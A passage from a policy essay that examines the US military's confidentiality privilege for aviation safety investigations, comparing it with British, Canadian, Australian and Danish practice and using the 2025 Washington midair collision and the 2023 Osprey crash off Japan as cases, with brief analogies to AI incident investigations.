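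The law also requires that, after a Class A aircraft accident, most members of the legal board come from outside the unit involved, unless the military has a good reason for an exception. A 2011 law lets the Secretary of Defense withhold data that aircraft record during routine flights, but only after deciding in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy. Anyone can ask to read that decision. No statute sets an equivalent requirement for the safety privilege.

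### Where the protection gives way

The strongest challenge to the privilege comes from criminal trials. Suppose the Air Force prosecutes the night-shift supervisor for neglecting his duty, and the mechanic testifies against him. The supervisor's lawyer would want to know whether the mechanic had told the safety board a different story. The Jencks Act, a federal law, gives defendants access to earlier statements by prosecution witnesses, which conflicts with the promise of confidentiality.

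The Department of Defense's mishap instruction sets out a procedure for this problem. The military first asserts the privilege, and the judge then reads the statement in private. If the judge decides that a fair trial requires disclosure of limited portions, the head of the military department may consider releasing them for that trial, with protective measures. That wording seems to leave the final decision with the military. But under the Jencks Act, a judge can strike a witness's testimony if the government refuses to hand over the statement, which could ruin the prosecution.

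So investigators cannot honestly promise the mechanic complete secrecy. They can promise not to use his statement to punish him, but a defence lawyer might read parts of it aloud to show he is unreliable.

Senior officials can also release privileged information voluntarily. If the head of a military department thinks exceptional circumstances justify a release, he must certify that the reasons are compelling and relate only to safety. A bereaved family's wish to know what happened, or public interest in a scandal, does not qualify. A senior Pentagon official then consults the other military departments and decides whether release would serve safety better than secrecy. The Secretary of Defense can also authorise a release.

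Under a 1989 agreement between the Department of Defense and the House Armed Services Committee, the chairman or senior minority member of either armed services committee in Congress can personally request a briefing on a privileged safety report. During the briefing, the committee's two leaders may read the parts of the report that they asked for. They may not have advance copies or share privileged information with the public, other agencies, other members of Congress or staff. The agreement therefore gives access to four people at any one time, and they cannot get help from the staff who normally analyse technical documents for them.

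Congress has recently asked for more information. Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025) reported on a provision that Senator Elizabeth Warren added to a committee report accompanying the annual defence bill. It gave the Pentagon until April 2026 to send the Senate Armed Services Committee executive summaries of safety investigations from January 2022 to July 2025, and also asked for summaries of what the services had done in response. The information would reach many more members than under the 1989 agreement, although instructions in a committee report do not normally have the force of law.

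### Why a private company cannot simply claim the privilege

The safety privilege belongs to the executive branch, and the courts' reasons for accepting it depend on that. In *Machin*, the D.C. Circuit was protecting a government programme that it connected with national defence. A frontier AI developer investigating an incident involving its own model is running a private programme, and may want to keep the results secret partly to avoid paying damages. The developer could not simply cite *Machin* if a court ordered it to hand over its analysis.

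A company can still benefit indirectly from the government's privilege. *Machin* protected statements from private parties who had helped the Air Force, but it described the information as privileged "in the hands of the Government". If a developer told military safety investigators in confidence about a dangerous test result, the military might be able to withhold that account. The developer's own logs, emails and drafts would need other protection, such as the statutes that cover certain civilian safety reports.

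American courts can recognise new privileges, so an AI developer could ask for one. But in *Weber Aircraft*, the Supreme Court relied partly on judges having accepted the military's privilege for about twenty years. It suggested that a new privilege might not get the same treatment under the Freedom of Information Act. The developer would also have to explain why the public should trust it to investigate itself without a second, open inquiry.

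### The United Kingdom

Britain publishes much more of what its military safety investigators conclude. Its main procedure is the Service Inquiry, in which a panel investigates a serious accident and recommends ways to prevent another. *The Armed Forces (Service Inquiries) Regulations 2008* (UK Government, 2008) set out how to convene a panel and how it must work. When a person subject to military law dies, the armed forces must hold an inquiry if they might learn anything of consequence from it (Defence Safety Authority, 2022).

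The UK Ministry of Defence regulates safety through its Defence Safety Authority. Under the authority's *DSA Standard 01.4*, its director general normally convenes an inquiry into a safety-related accident, though a military command may hold one if he decides not to. The authority's Defence Accident Investigation Branch supports these inquiries and conducts less formal ones. It describes its investigations as "no-blame" and also covers near misses. For military aviation, the ministry's *RA1420* requires a full-time, independent panel to investigate all aspects of an occurrence and write a comprehensive report.

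The Defence Safety Authority (2025) has published inquiry reports for every year from 2011 to 2025. British readers can therefore see the kinds of findings and recommendations that the US Air Force would withhold.

The protection of witnesses is weaker. In early 2022, the Defence Safety Authority consulted on changing the 2008 regulations to protect evidence that its inquiries obtain, which suggests that it thought the existing rules insufficient. According to an undated statement on its consultation page, the authority has reviewed the feedback and is considering how best to achieve its aim, and the full government response is pending. A "no-blame" investigation does not set out to find fault, but the label does not in itself stop police, or lawyers in a civil case, from seeking what a witness told the panel.

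### Canada and Australia

Canada comes closer to publishing findings while restricting their use. The Royal Canadian Air Force's Directorate of Flight Safety investigates military air accidents under authority from the Aeronautics Act, Canada's main aviation law. It publishes reports on serious accidents, including the investigators' conclusions about cause. The reports carry a notice that everything except the factual section may be used only to prevent accidents.

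A notice on a report gives weaker protection than a law because a court doesn't have to follow it. Canada's Aeronautics Act gives stronger protection when an accident involves both military aviation and civilians. It generally treats witnesses' statements to investigators as privileged and bars their use against the people who made them, although a court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the privilege. When an accident involves only the military, protection depends more on the armed forces' own flight safety rules. A Canadian mechanic might get much the same assurance as an American one, but he would probably see the finding about staffing published.

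Australia held two inquiries after an Army MRH-90 Taipan helicopter crashed off Queensland in July 2023, killing all four people on board. The Defence Flight Safety Bureau carried out a safety investigation. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, who is outside the ordinary chain of command, set up the other inquiry, which was led by a retired judge and heard much of its evidence in public.

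Australia treats witnesses in that second kind of inquiry differently than the United States does. An inquiry can compel people to answer even if they incriminate themselves, but the law generally prevents courts and military tribunals from using those answers against them, except in a prosecution for false testimony. This protection does not depend on secrecy. The hypothetical mechanic could explain the skipped inspection in front of the pilot's family, and prosecutors could not use his words to convict him. But his colleagues would hear them too, and prosecutors could still look for other evidence.

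### Accidents that involve more than one country

These differences become a practical problem when aircraft from two countries collide. If an aviation mishap involves American forces and those of another NATO member, the Department of Defense requires a combined safety investigation under NATO agreement STANAG 3531. A different agreement covers accidents at sea. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States also share a standard they may use for accidents involving two or more of them.

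American investigators may promise confidentiality only if every partner would protect the US part of the report, so a single country that would not protect it prevents them from making that promise to American witnesses. In return, US safety centres respect any privilege that a partner claims over its own part of the report, as far as American law permits. The American members also send a separate report to their own safety centre.

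An AI incident could cross borders just as easily, with the developer in one country and the damaged servers in another. No combined board exists to investigate such incidents, and a promise of confidentiality made under one country's law might give little protection in the other's courts.

### Could governments publish findings but restrict their use?

The United States already publishes the legal investigation's opinion about the cause of an air crash but restricts how it can be used, and Canada's notices apply a similar idea to safety reports. The Air Force could in principle treat the safety board's findings the same way. For example, it would publish a finding that short staffing on a night shift led to a skipped inspection, but nobody could use it to discipline the mechanic or win a lawsuit. Other air forces could then check their own night shifts, and the pilot's family would know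 why he crashed.

People can still act on a finding without offering it as evidence. The farmer's lawyer could read about the staff shortage, request the rosters, and question everyone who was on duty. The mechanic's commander could do much the same. A stricter law could also ban this indirect use, but it would be hard to prove where a lawyer got an idea. Withholding the finding makes it harder for the lawyer to know where to look.

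Publication can also do harm outside court. The mechanic's colleagues may blame him, and another employer may decide not to hire him. A company preparing to sell shares would worry about investors as well as judges, so a rule of evidence would give it only part of the protection it wanted.

Investigators might also delay a warning until they were sure if they expected the public to read their first guesses. In *Lofgren*, Judge Richardson cited an earlier ruling that the privilege lets investigators speculate and make recommendations quickly, before the facts fully support them. A quick recommendation is valuable when other aircraft with the same hydraulic line are still flying.

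That argument supports protecting drafts more than it supports protecting final findings. The Air Force could circulate an early warning in confidence, finish the investigation, and then publish its conclusions without the witness statements or anything that would identify a confidential source. This would not always be possible, because some findings depend on information that only one person could have given. If only the mechanic knew why he skipped the inspection, publishing the reason would reveal that he had talked.

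Publishing with restrictions therefore looks workable for many findings but much riskier for statements. The British and Canadian reports show that armed forces can publish conclusions about cause and still run a safety programme, but not whether witnesses there are as candid as American witnesses who are promised confidentiality.

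## Does a promise of confidentiality make people speak, and does that prevent accidents?

The argument for the safety privilege is that people tell investigators more when the law protects what they say, and that what they say prevents accidents. Either claim could be true without the other. The mechanic might speak freely to investigators whose recommendations nobody carries out, or the Air Force might learn enough from flight recorders to prevent the next crash without his account. Court rulings provide little evidence, because in *Weber Aircraft* the Supreme Court accepted the first claim on the basis of a general's sworn statement.

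### A simple model of the decision to speak

A witness will probably speak if V > p × C, where V is the value he places on speaking, p is the chance that someone will use his statement against him, and C is the harm he would suffer if they did. He might value speaking because of his conscience or because he doesn't want another pilot to get hurt.

The numbers in the table are invented. Each witness values speaking at 10 on an arbitrary scale. Each believes there is a 60% chance that someone will use his statement against him if he has no promise of confidentiality, and a 10% chance if he has one. Some risk remains even with a promise because files leak and judges sometimes order disclosure.

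| Witness | Cost if someone uses the statement | Expected cost without a promise | Expected cost with a promise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who fears only embarrassment | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | Speaks either way |
| The mechanic, who fears for his career | 50 | 30 | 5 | Speaks only with a promise |
| A mechanic who falsified the log and fears prison | 200 | 120 | 20 | Stays silent either way |

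The promise makes a difference only to the mechanic who fears for his career. This supports the Air Force's rule that investigators should save promises for reluctant witnesses whose accounts they need. The promise also works only if the mechanic trusts it. He will speak only if he thinks the chance of misuse is below 20%, so if he has heard about a leak and puts the chance at 30%, he will stay silent.

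Protection could also make people less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mechanics in one fleet skip 100 inspections a year and that one skipped inspection in 100 leads to a crash, so the fleet loses about one aircraft a year. Confidential statements reveal a staff shortage, and fixing it prevents 40 of the skipped inspections. If mechanics worry less about punishment and skip a tenth more than they otherwise would, the total is 66, still a large improvement. But if the statements reveal little and prevent only five skipped inspections, the total rises to about 105. The statements would have to prevent about 9% of skipped inspections to offset that loss of deterrence.

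The military's confidentiality rules probably weaken deterrence only slightly. A commander can still use the maintenance log to punish a mechanic, and the promise of confidentiality takes away no evidence if the mechanic would never have talked without it. Deterrence suffers mainly when investigators promise confidentiality to someone who would have talked anyway. Immunity would weaken deterrence more than confidentiality does.

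In *Learning from Incidents*, Christensen (2007) used a similar scheme that weighs what people gain from reporting against their fear of the consequences. He added the practical conditions that people know the reporting system exists and find it easy to use. Christensen was a director at Denmark's civil aviation regulator, which by then had tried both breaking confidentiality and guaranteeing it.

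### Denmark and other civil aviation evidence

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the regulator to disclose the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the regulator extra information. According to Christensen, there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who was head of incident investigation at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. By 2000, people in the industry were worried that air traffic controllers, too, were not reporting cases in which aircraft had come too close together. The controllers feared sanctions, especially if they were partly to blame.

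In 2001 Parliament required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report safety problems, and they could be fined if they didn't. Anyone who reported an incident within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined for it, except in cases such as sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The regulator could not release the reports to the public, and breaching confidentiality became an offence. An employer could still retrain a controller or take him off duty, but not as a punishment.

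The Danish reform is more generous than the American military's arrangement because it protects people for what they did as well as for what they said. But its immunity does not apply to accidents, after which US investigators most often need to promise confidentiality. The reform is therefore better evidence about reports of near misses than about interviews after a crash.

Reports of operational problems, which mostly come from pilots, rose by more than 75% after the change, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% concerned air traffic control, including many events of a type that nobody had previously reported. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a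 year up to March 2007, so the increase lasted.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to confidentiality, because Denmark introduced a legal duty to report, immunity and secrecy at the same time and had no comparison group. The 75% increase may also have started from a low point. If the regulator measured it from the depressed level of 1998, pilots were still reporting slightly less than in 1996. The earlier collapse in reporting is in some ways more useful evidence, because the main change in 1997 was that reports became public. But that evidence covers only one country over two years and comes from an official whose agency wanted the reform.

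American air traffic controllers also reported much more after the FAA gave them their own confidential, non-punitive programme. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, found that controllers had previously sent NASA's reporting system at most 1,689 reports in a year, whereas NASA received 8,474 through the new programme in 2010. Officials at NASA's system also thought the new reports were more candid and detailed, though this was an opinion rather than a measurement.

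Something other than protection must explain much of this fivefold increase, because NASA's system already protected controllers from most FAA discipline. The new programme came with a labour agreement and local committees that investigated and resolved each report. Controllers may therefore have had more reason to think that reporting would change something, which in the model means a higher V.

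Prosecution seems to discourage reporting. In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam abandoned their take-off when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors prosecuted three controllers, who were found partly to blame but not punished. The journalist Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, linked the case to a 50% drop, apparently in incident reports.

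The results of these comparisons are consistent, so protection probably encourages people to report. But none of the comparisons isolates the effect of a promise of confidentiality, and they measure the number of reports, not how honestly a witness answers questions after a fatal crash.

### Candour in the US armed forces

There is less evidence from the military. After a series of fatal crashes, Congress created the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety to study non-combat mishaps. Its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) counted 6,079 mishaps of Classes A to C in fiscal years 2013 to 2018, in which 198 people died. The commissioners also held hundreds of meetings with aircrews and mechanics. They kept commanders out of meetings with their subordinates and did not record who said what.

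One junior Marine told the commission that his unit was reusing $5 disposable aircraft filters because money for new ones had suddenly been withdrawn. This is much like the hypothetical mechanic's reason for skipping an inspection, and the commission learned of it without relying on the safety privilege. The commissioners believed that keeping commanders out made people more open. They may well be right, but they did not test this.

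The commission was more critical of what the services did with the information they had. Commercial airlines closely track minor accidents and near misses, but the commission found that the services did not. It noted that a Class A mishap leads to a full investigation while a near miss leads only to a hazard report, even though a few inches can separate the two. The Department of Defense also required the services to run several programmes for collecting safety information before an accident, including one for voluntary reports, but did not enforce this.

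Poor records made the problem worse, because a promise of confidentiality can't do much good if investigators don't record human error and its causes. A specialist at one service's safety centre told the commission that about seven in ten Class A reports cited at least one standard code for human error or its causes, compared with three in ten Class C reports. The commission also quoted a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that the services' safety centres did not collect standardised data, so the Pentagon had trouble comparing their mishaps.

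These findings show little about how often fear of reprisal keeps military witnesses quiet. The best evidence comes from a civilian investigation of an Army accident, which suggests that fear may not be the main obstacle to speaking.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In February 2026, the NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress the analysis from the agency's final report on the collision.

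Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial flights. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The total averages 390 a month, the same figure that Homendy (2026) gave in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* for aircraft passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

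Pilots reported far fewer encounters than the radar data showed. One set of voluntary reports mentioned about 18 close calls a year near the airport. In many of the other encounters, the pilots may have seen each other and thought there was nothing to report, or may not have noticed the other aircraft. Even completely candid pilots could not have described the full pattern that the radar data showed.

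The helicopter's brigade reported even less. Its pilots had submitted no operational hazard reports on any subject in the year before the collision. Yet the NTSB found a generally non-punitive climate in the brigade, where people felt comfortable raising concerns with safety officers and commanders. The pilots whom investigators interviewed gave no reason for not using the reporting system. Homendy cites research in which pilots attributed not reporting to the effort of filing, doubt that reports would lead to improvements, and fear of the consequences. Confidentiality would address only the fear. The NTSB told the Army to survey its helicopter pilots to find out what was stopping them from reporting.

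The Army also had few people to study any reports it received. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only about half his time on flight safety. A 2023 GAO study had found similar problems in National Guard helicopter units.

At the FAA, by contrast, some air traffic staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist would not talk until her retirement was final. Even so, controllers filed 520 reports about the airport through their confidential programme between January 2011 and August 2023, and said they were comfortable using it. This suggests that a protected channel can work even where people are afraid to speak openly.

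But the FAA did not act on the most important warnings. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing the part of the helicopter route beside the airport. They made further proposals in later years, and members of the group recalled hearing little about why their superiors did not adopt them. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for movements on the ground.

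An automated FAA system also flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the events as a near midair collision. The Army did not take part in the national programme for sharing aviation safety data, and helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

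A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft landing on the runway the jet was using. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the route's placement among the probable causes, along with the FAA's failure to review its data and act on earlier recommendations. The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts in March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and nearly twelve years after the near miss that prompted the controllers' first proposal.

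### Whether more reports mean fewer accidents

Denmark's experience is more encouraging. Its new reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. It analysed the reports and found that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen's figures for private aviation show 23 such incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, and then a steady fall to 9 in 2006.

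The rise in 2003 may mean that the campaign made pilots more likely to report incursions, and a later loss of interest could explain part of the fall. However, the total number of reports of all kinds stayed high, so a general decline in reporting probably does not explain the fall. This is a plausible case of reports making an airport safer, although incursions are not accidents and Denmark had no similar airport without a campaign to compare it with.

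Safety can also improve without better reporting. FlightGlobal described an independent study cited by Eurocontrol, which found that European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on a lack of legal protection in most countries. But the reported improvement was based at least partly on how well countries complied with Eurocontrol's rules, so it does not show that accidents fell.

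Leaders of the US military services' safety centres told the 2020 commission that mishaps had declined over several decades but that the same kinds of mishap kept happening every year. The services had been taking confidential statements throughout that time. The statements may have prevented many other accidents, but they did not ensure that the services fixed the problems they already knew about.

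### The overall mishap trend

Both supporters and critics of the privilege could cite the accident figures. Class A aircraft mishaps rose 55% between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, according to Pentagon data that Defense One reviewed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* notes that the figures Senator Warren released in November 2025 were rates per 100,000 flight hours and left out the last two months of fiscal 2024. The magazine itself counted 54 Class A mishaps in fiscal 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in fiscal 2025. The Air Force's preliminary figures showed a further decline in 2026.

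The privilege existed throughout the rise and the fall in accident rates, so it can't easily explain either. It also covered every service, yet their accident rates diverged. The 2020 commission found that between fiscal 2007–2012 and fiscal 2013–2018, the Army's average Class A accident rate fell from 1.77 to 1.19 per 100,000 flight hours, while the Marine Corps' rate rose from 2.43 to 3.30. The commission linked the Marine Corps' rate to overworked crews, too little flying time and maintenance shortcuts. We can't tell from these figures whether either rate would have been different without the privilege.

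The Air Force decided in August 2024 to brief mechanics on privileged findings, and in the following fiscal year it had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade. The decision may not have caused that result. The Army, which the decision did not cover, matched its own ten-year low in the same year, and serious mishaps are rare enough that the number can change a good deal from one year to the next by chance.

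The Air Force could learn more from records it already has. For each crash, it could compare the causes the safety board identified with those in the legal board's report, count how often a confidential statement revealed something important that the legal board missed, and then check whether anyone fixed the problem. Outsiders can attempt this only when a safety board's conclusions become public, as happened after an Osprey crashed off Japan in 2023.

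## What did the Osprey crashes reveal about the cost of secrecy?

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. The Air Force held a safety investigation and a legal investigation, and the confidential safety report later leaked. The leak lets readers compare the two reports and ask whether secrecy had hidden a danger the crew needed to know about.

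### The warnings before the crash

A gearbox on each wingtip carries power from the engine to the rotor. Inside it, small gears called pinions turn around a larger central gear. The high-speed set has five pinions and the low-speed set has six. Damaged gears can shed metal chips into the oil. A magnetic detector catches the chips, applies an electric current to burn them off, and alerts the crew.

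According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the crew received the first alert about 49 minutes before the crash, another 23 seconds later, and a third 12 minutes after that. At that point the flight manual advised landing "as soon as practical", which left the time and place to the pilot. The aircraft was about ten miles from a suitable airfield, but he continued towards Okinawa, almost 300 nautical miles away across open water.

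After two more alerts, the detector found a chip that it could not burn off. The manual now called for landing "as soon as possible", and the crew turned towards Yakushima, about 60 miles away. As they approached the runway, a piece of a broken high-speed pinion ground the teeth off the central gear in the left gearbox. The left rotor lost power and the aircraft rolled over, and by then the pilots could not have saved it.

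Ospreys often produced chip alerts that turned out to be harmless. Michael Conley, the general who led the legal board, told reporters that the pilots had followed their training by reading the checklists and checking for other signs of trouble, according to Military.com's *Gearbox, Crew Blamed for Deadly Japan Osprey Crash* (2024). Air Force Special Operations Command, which operated the aircraft, has since told crews to land as soon as practical after one alert and as soon as possible after two. Under that rule, the crew would have been looking for the nearest safe landing place within half a minute of the first alert.

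### Comparing the two reports

The Air Force published the legal report in August 2024. It named the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions as the causes. It also criticised the V-22 Joint Program Office, the part of Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) that manages the Osprey for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. The office had assessed the gearbox several times and found that an internal failure was unlikely but could destroy the aircraft. It had not always told the services about these findings, and nobody had changed how crews learned to respond to gearbox alerts.

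Later that month, Military.com's *Flaw in Osprey Gears Was Known a Decade Prior* (2024) described the leaked safety report. The Air Force Safety Center declined to authenticate parts of the report. The table compares the leaked report with the public legal report and its supporting records.

| Subject | Public report and supporting records | Leaked safety report |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A high-speed pinion in the left gearbox | The same |
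| Why it cracked | Undetermined, because later damage had obscured the evidence | Most likely an inclusion, a tiny impurity in the steel |
| Earlier failures | Seven low-speed pinions, confirmed or suspected to have failed because of inclusions | Seven low-speed pinions, five of them because of inclusions |
| The program office | It gave safety assessments too little attention and did not keep the services properly informed | It did not fully process a 2014 risk assessment, which had itself underestimated the danger to high-speed gears |
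| The crew | The pilot's decisions were a cause | The crew did not heed the warnings |

Much of the attention after the leak went to the seven earlier failures, which dated back to 2013, but they were not known only to the safety board. The trade publication The Air Current found the same number in an engineering report cleared for public release. The Associated Press' *Weak spots in metal may have led to fatal Osprey crash* had also reported them, using supplementary crash documents, about a week after the legal report came out. Still, the public report's section on past risk assessments omits the number of failures, so a reader would have had to search technical records to find it.

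The leaked report's analysis of the number was more useful than the number itself. Inclusions occur more or less at random in the steel, so a larger volume of gears should contain more. The low-speed pinions weigh nearly four times as much as the high-speed ones, according to The Air Current. Five inclusion failures in the low-speed gears would therefore suggest slightly more than one in the high-speed gears. The safety board similarly concluded that one such failure could be expected.

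The safety board was also more willing to name a probable cause of the crack, as supporters of the privilege would expect. But a legal board can blame an inclusion too if it has enough evidence. Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC releases CV-22B Accident Investigation Board report* publicly attributes a November 2024 mishap in New Mexico, in which nobody was hurt, to an inclusion in a different gear.

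The public therefore got the basic facts, but not the safety board's clearest account of how the program office had handled them. The legal report described the pilot's mistakes minute by minute and the office's mistakes only in general terms. The Air Current argues that the pilot took much of the blame because so little information about the defect was public.

### Did the privilege hide the danger?

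The safety board began its work after the crash, so keeping its report secret cannot have kept the crew from knowing about the risk. The documents that might have helped them were risk assessments by engineers at Bell, the company responsible for the Osprey's gearboxes. According to The Air Current, Bell, its partner Boeing and NAVAIR had known about inclusions in the gear steel since 2011. The publication counted ten in-flight component failures attributed to these inclusions in the decade before the crash, and all ten aircraft had landed safely.

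Bell's engineers estimated the danger from how often inclusions had cracked gears, how much steel the critical gears contained, and how likely a crack was to destroy the gearbox before the pilot could land. They had little evidence for the last of these. In 2014 they assumed that half of such failures would produce detectable chips and end in a safe precautionary landing.

Their estimates ranged from about one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours to more than one per million, compared with a standard of one per billion for commercial airliners. The Osprey fleet has flown over 700,000 hours. The chance of at least one catastrophic failure in that time would be about 7% at the lowest estimated rate and about 50% at one per million hours.

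These estimates assumed that pilots would land promptly after a chip alert, but the flight manual did not require them to. Interviews after the crash showed that Osprey crew members had different ideas about what chips meant and how quickly a gearbox could fail. Somebody needed to change the manual or explain the assumption to the pilots, and neither step would have required making the assessments public.

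The Department of Defense requires representatives of a system's users to agree formally before a program accepts a serious risk. The legal board asked the program office's head of safety whether the Air Force had agreed to the serious risks identified in 2014 and 2020. The official did not know of any agreement and said the risks "were not processed". The exchange is in the public transcript, although the Air Force redacted much of the rest of the interview.

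The leaked report adds that NAVAIR withheld payments, hoping a contractor would correct the steel. Inclusion failures continued, which suggested to the safety board that the financial pressure had not worked. The report does not explain why the program office did not finish processing the 2014 assessment.

The program office's failure to act explains much more than the safety privilege does. The assessments were not public, but the legal board discussed them openly, so the Air Force apparently did not treat their basic findings as privileged. Even if the findings had been privileged, the rules would have allowed the office to share them with aircrews for safety purposes.

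Privilege may still have slowed information sharing in ways that are hard to see from outside. Some of the earlier gear failures may have led to their own safety investigations, with privileged findings that the services did not share with each other. More generally, privilege prevents outsiders from pointing out when insiders have ignored a finding.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the Bell assessments would be an internal list of known hazards that nobody has fixed. The reasons for promising witnesses confidentiality do not justify hiding records a company already has.

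### What the auditors and the Navy found

Two official reviews published in December 2025 suggest that the gearbox was part of a wider problem. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reported four fatal Osprey accidents since 2022, which killed 20 service members. It also found that serious accidents (Class A and B, which include any that cause at least $600,000 in damage) had become more frequent.

*Osprey Aircraft*, Moldafsky's (2026) testimony to Congress for GAO, compares the average rates of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 with those in fiscal 2023 and 2024. The Marine Corps' rate rose from 8.58 to 13.93, and the Air Force's rose from 50.58 to 88.74. The Navy, which began using its Ospreys in fiscal 2021, had no serious accidents.

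The later figures are based on only 18 accidents, and the Air Force has 52 Ospreys, so chance could account for some of the change. Program staff also told GAO that the Osprey's expensive parts put accidents in higher damage classes, according to Breaking Defense's *GAO finds V-22 ‘serious accident’ rate shot up in 2023, 2024*. That might help explain why the Osprey has a higher rate than other aircraft, but it doesn't obviously explain the increase.

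GAO's findings on known risks bear more directly on secrecy. The program office had identified 79 risk assessments since 2010, and 34 of them were unresolved in June 2025. It had not analysed or responded to 19 of the risks, and it was monitoring the other 15 before deciding what to do. Six of those 15 were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the program has accepted. The median age of the remaining 28 was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years.

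The program office and the services also did not routinely share hazard and accident reports with Osprey units in other services. From 2020 to 2025 they held no joint conference on emergency procedures, so one service could change its practices without the others readily finding out. Officials attributed the unresolved risks to unclear priorities, shifting funding, difficult engineering and poor communication with the units that fly the Osprey, and did not mention the safety privilege. However, GAO recommended that the services review their agreements on sharing safety information, so formal barriers may have contributed.

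Osprey units had also listed staffing and training among their top safety concerns, and maintenance personnel told GAO that they were overstretched. The program office considered these problems outside its risk process because each service manages its own people. In the hypothetical crash, a safety board might find that the night shift was short of mechanics and that the office responsible for the aircraft had no process for dealing with the shortage.

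The Navy's own review reached similar conclusions. NAVAIR ordered it in September 2023, two months before the crash off Japan. It found that the Osprey had 12 Class A mishaps in four years, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks*. In five of them, a risk already in NAVAIR's database led to catastrophe because nobody had dealt with it adequately or in time. The Navy does not expect to finish fixing the gearbox until 2034.

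Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 did not set up ways to check whether anyone carried out their recommendations. The 2025 review listed 32 actions and concluded that the Osprey could keep flying safely under existing controls, but warned that failing to act on its findings would make another catastrophic accident more likely.

Publicity has not produced quick solutions either. The gear problem had been public for ten months when GAO counted the 34 unresolved assessments. The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's five recommendations, but all five were still open in July 2026. Openness can let outsiders see and complain about a delay, but somebody still has to pay for and install new parts.

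### Families, Congress and the case for confidentiality

Secrecy did make oversight harder. In June 2024, NAVAIR's commander, Vice Admiral Carl Chebi, told a House hearing that the Osprey had suffered a material failure "that we have never seen before". That was accurate if he meant the high-speed pinion, but seven pinions next to the high-speed set had already failed. A member of Congress who knew that could have asked why the program office had not expected the eighth failure. Copp (2024), in *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon*, reported the same day that lawmakers had still not received the details they wanted about the gearboxes.

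The families of the eight airmen received in-person briefings and copies of the legal report, according to Air Force Special Operations Command's *CV-22 accident investigation report released*. By late August 2024, some were looking for lawyers. Families of Marines killed in a June 2022 Osprey crash in California had already sued Bell, Boeing and the engine manufacturer, Rolls-Royce. A leaked safety report might help a family decide what to ask for in a lawsuit, but the ruling in *Lofgren* suggests a judge might not let them use it.

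Captain John Sax was one of the five Marines killed in California, in a crash involving a clutch problem that the Marine Corps had known about for more than a decade. After GAO published its report, his widow, Amber Sax, told Defense One that the military had not properly assessed the risks and that he had died as a result. She was mainly criticizing the failure to act, but families cannot easily judge whether the military has acted if they do not know what its investigators recommended.

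In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) made a broader case for disclosure, arguing that withholding even basic information from safety investigations prevents Congress from checking whether the services have fixed the problems behind recent crashes. She wrote that safety reports are not available to Congress, which slightly overstates the restriction, since a few committee leaders can request briefings.

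The Air Force Safety Center says that safety investigations work well because their analysis stays inside the military and has limited uses. It regards the legal investigation as the proper way to inform the public. Its argument is a reasonable defence of keeping witness statements confidential, and perhaps also technical advice from Bell's engineers, who might be less frank if their words could be used in a lawsuit. The argument is weaker when the military withholds a conclusion about what a government office did with a risk assessment in 2014, especially if documents alone could support that conclusion.

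### The summaries due in April 2026

Warren worked with Senator Dan Sullivan on a requirement, which accompanied the 2026 defence bill, for summaries of safety investigations and the services' responses to them. The summaries were due on 1 April 2026 and had to cover January 2022 to July 2025, a period that includes all four fatal Osprey crashes.

It is unclear how binding the requirement was. Warren's letter calls it a provision in the Senate's version of the bill, while Defense One places it in a committee report attached to the bill. If Defense One is right, the Pentagon had strong political reasons to comply but probably no legal duty.

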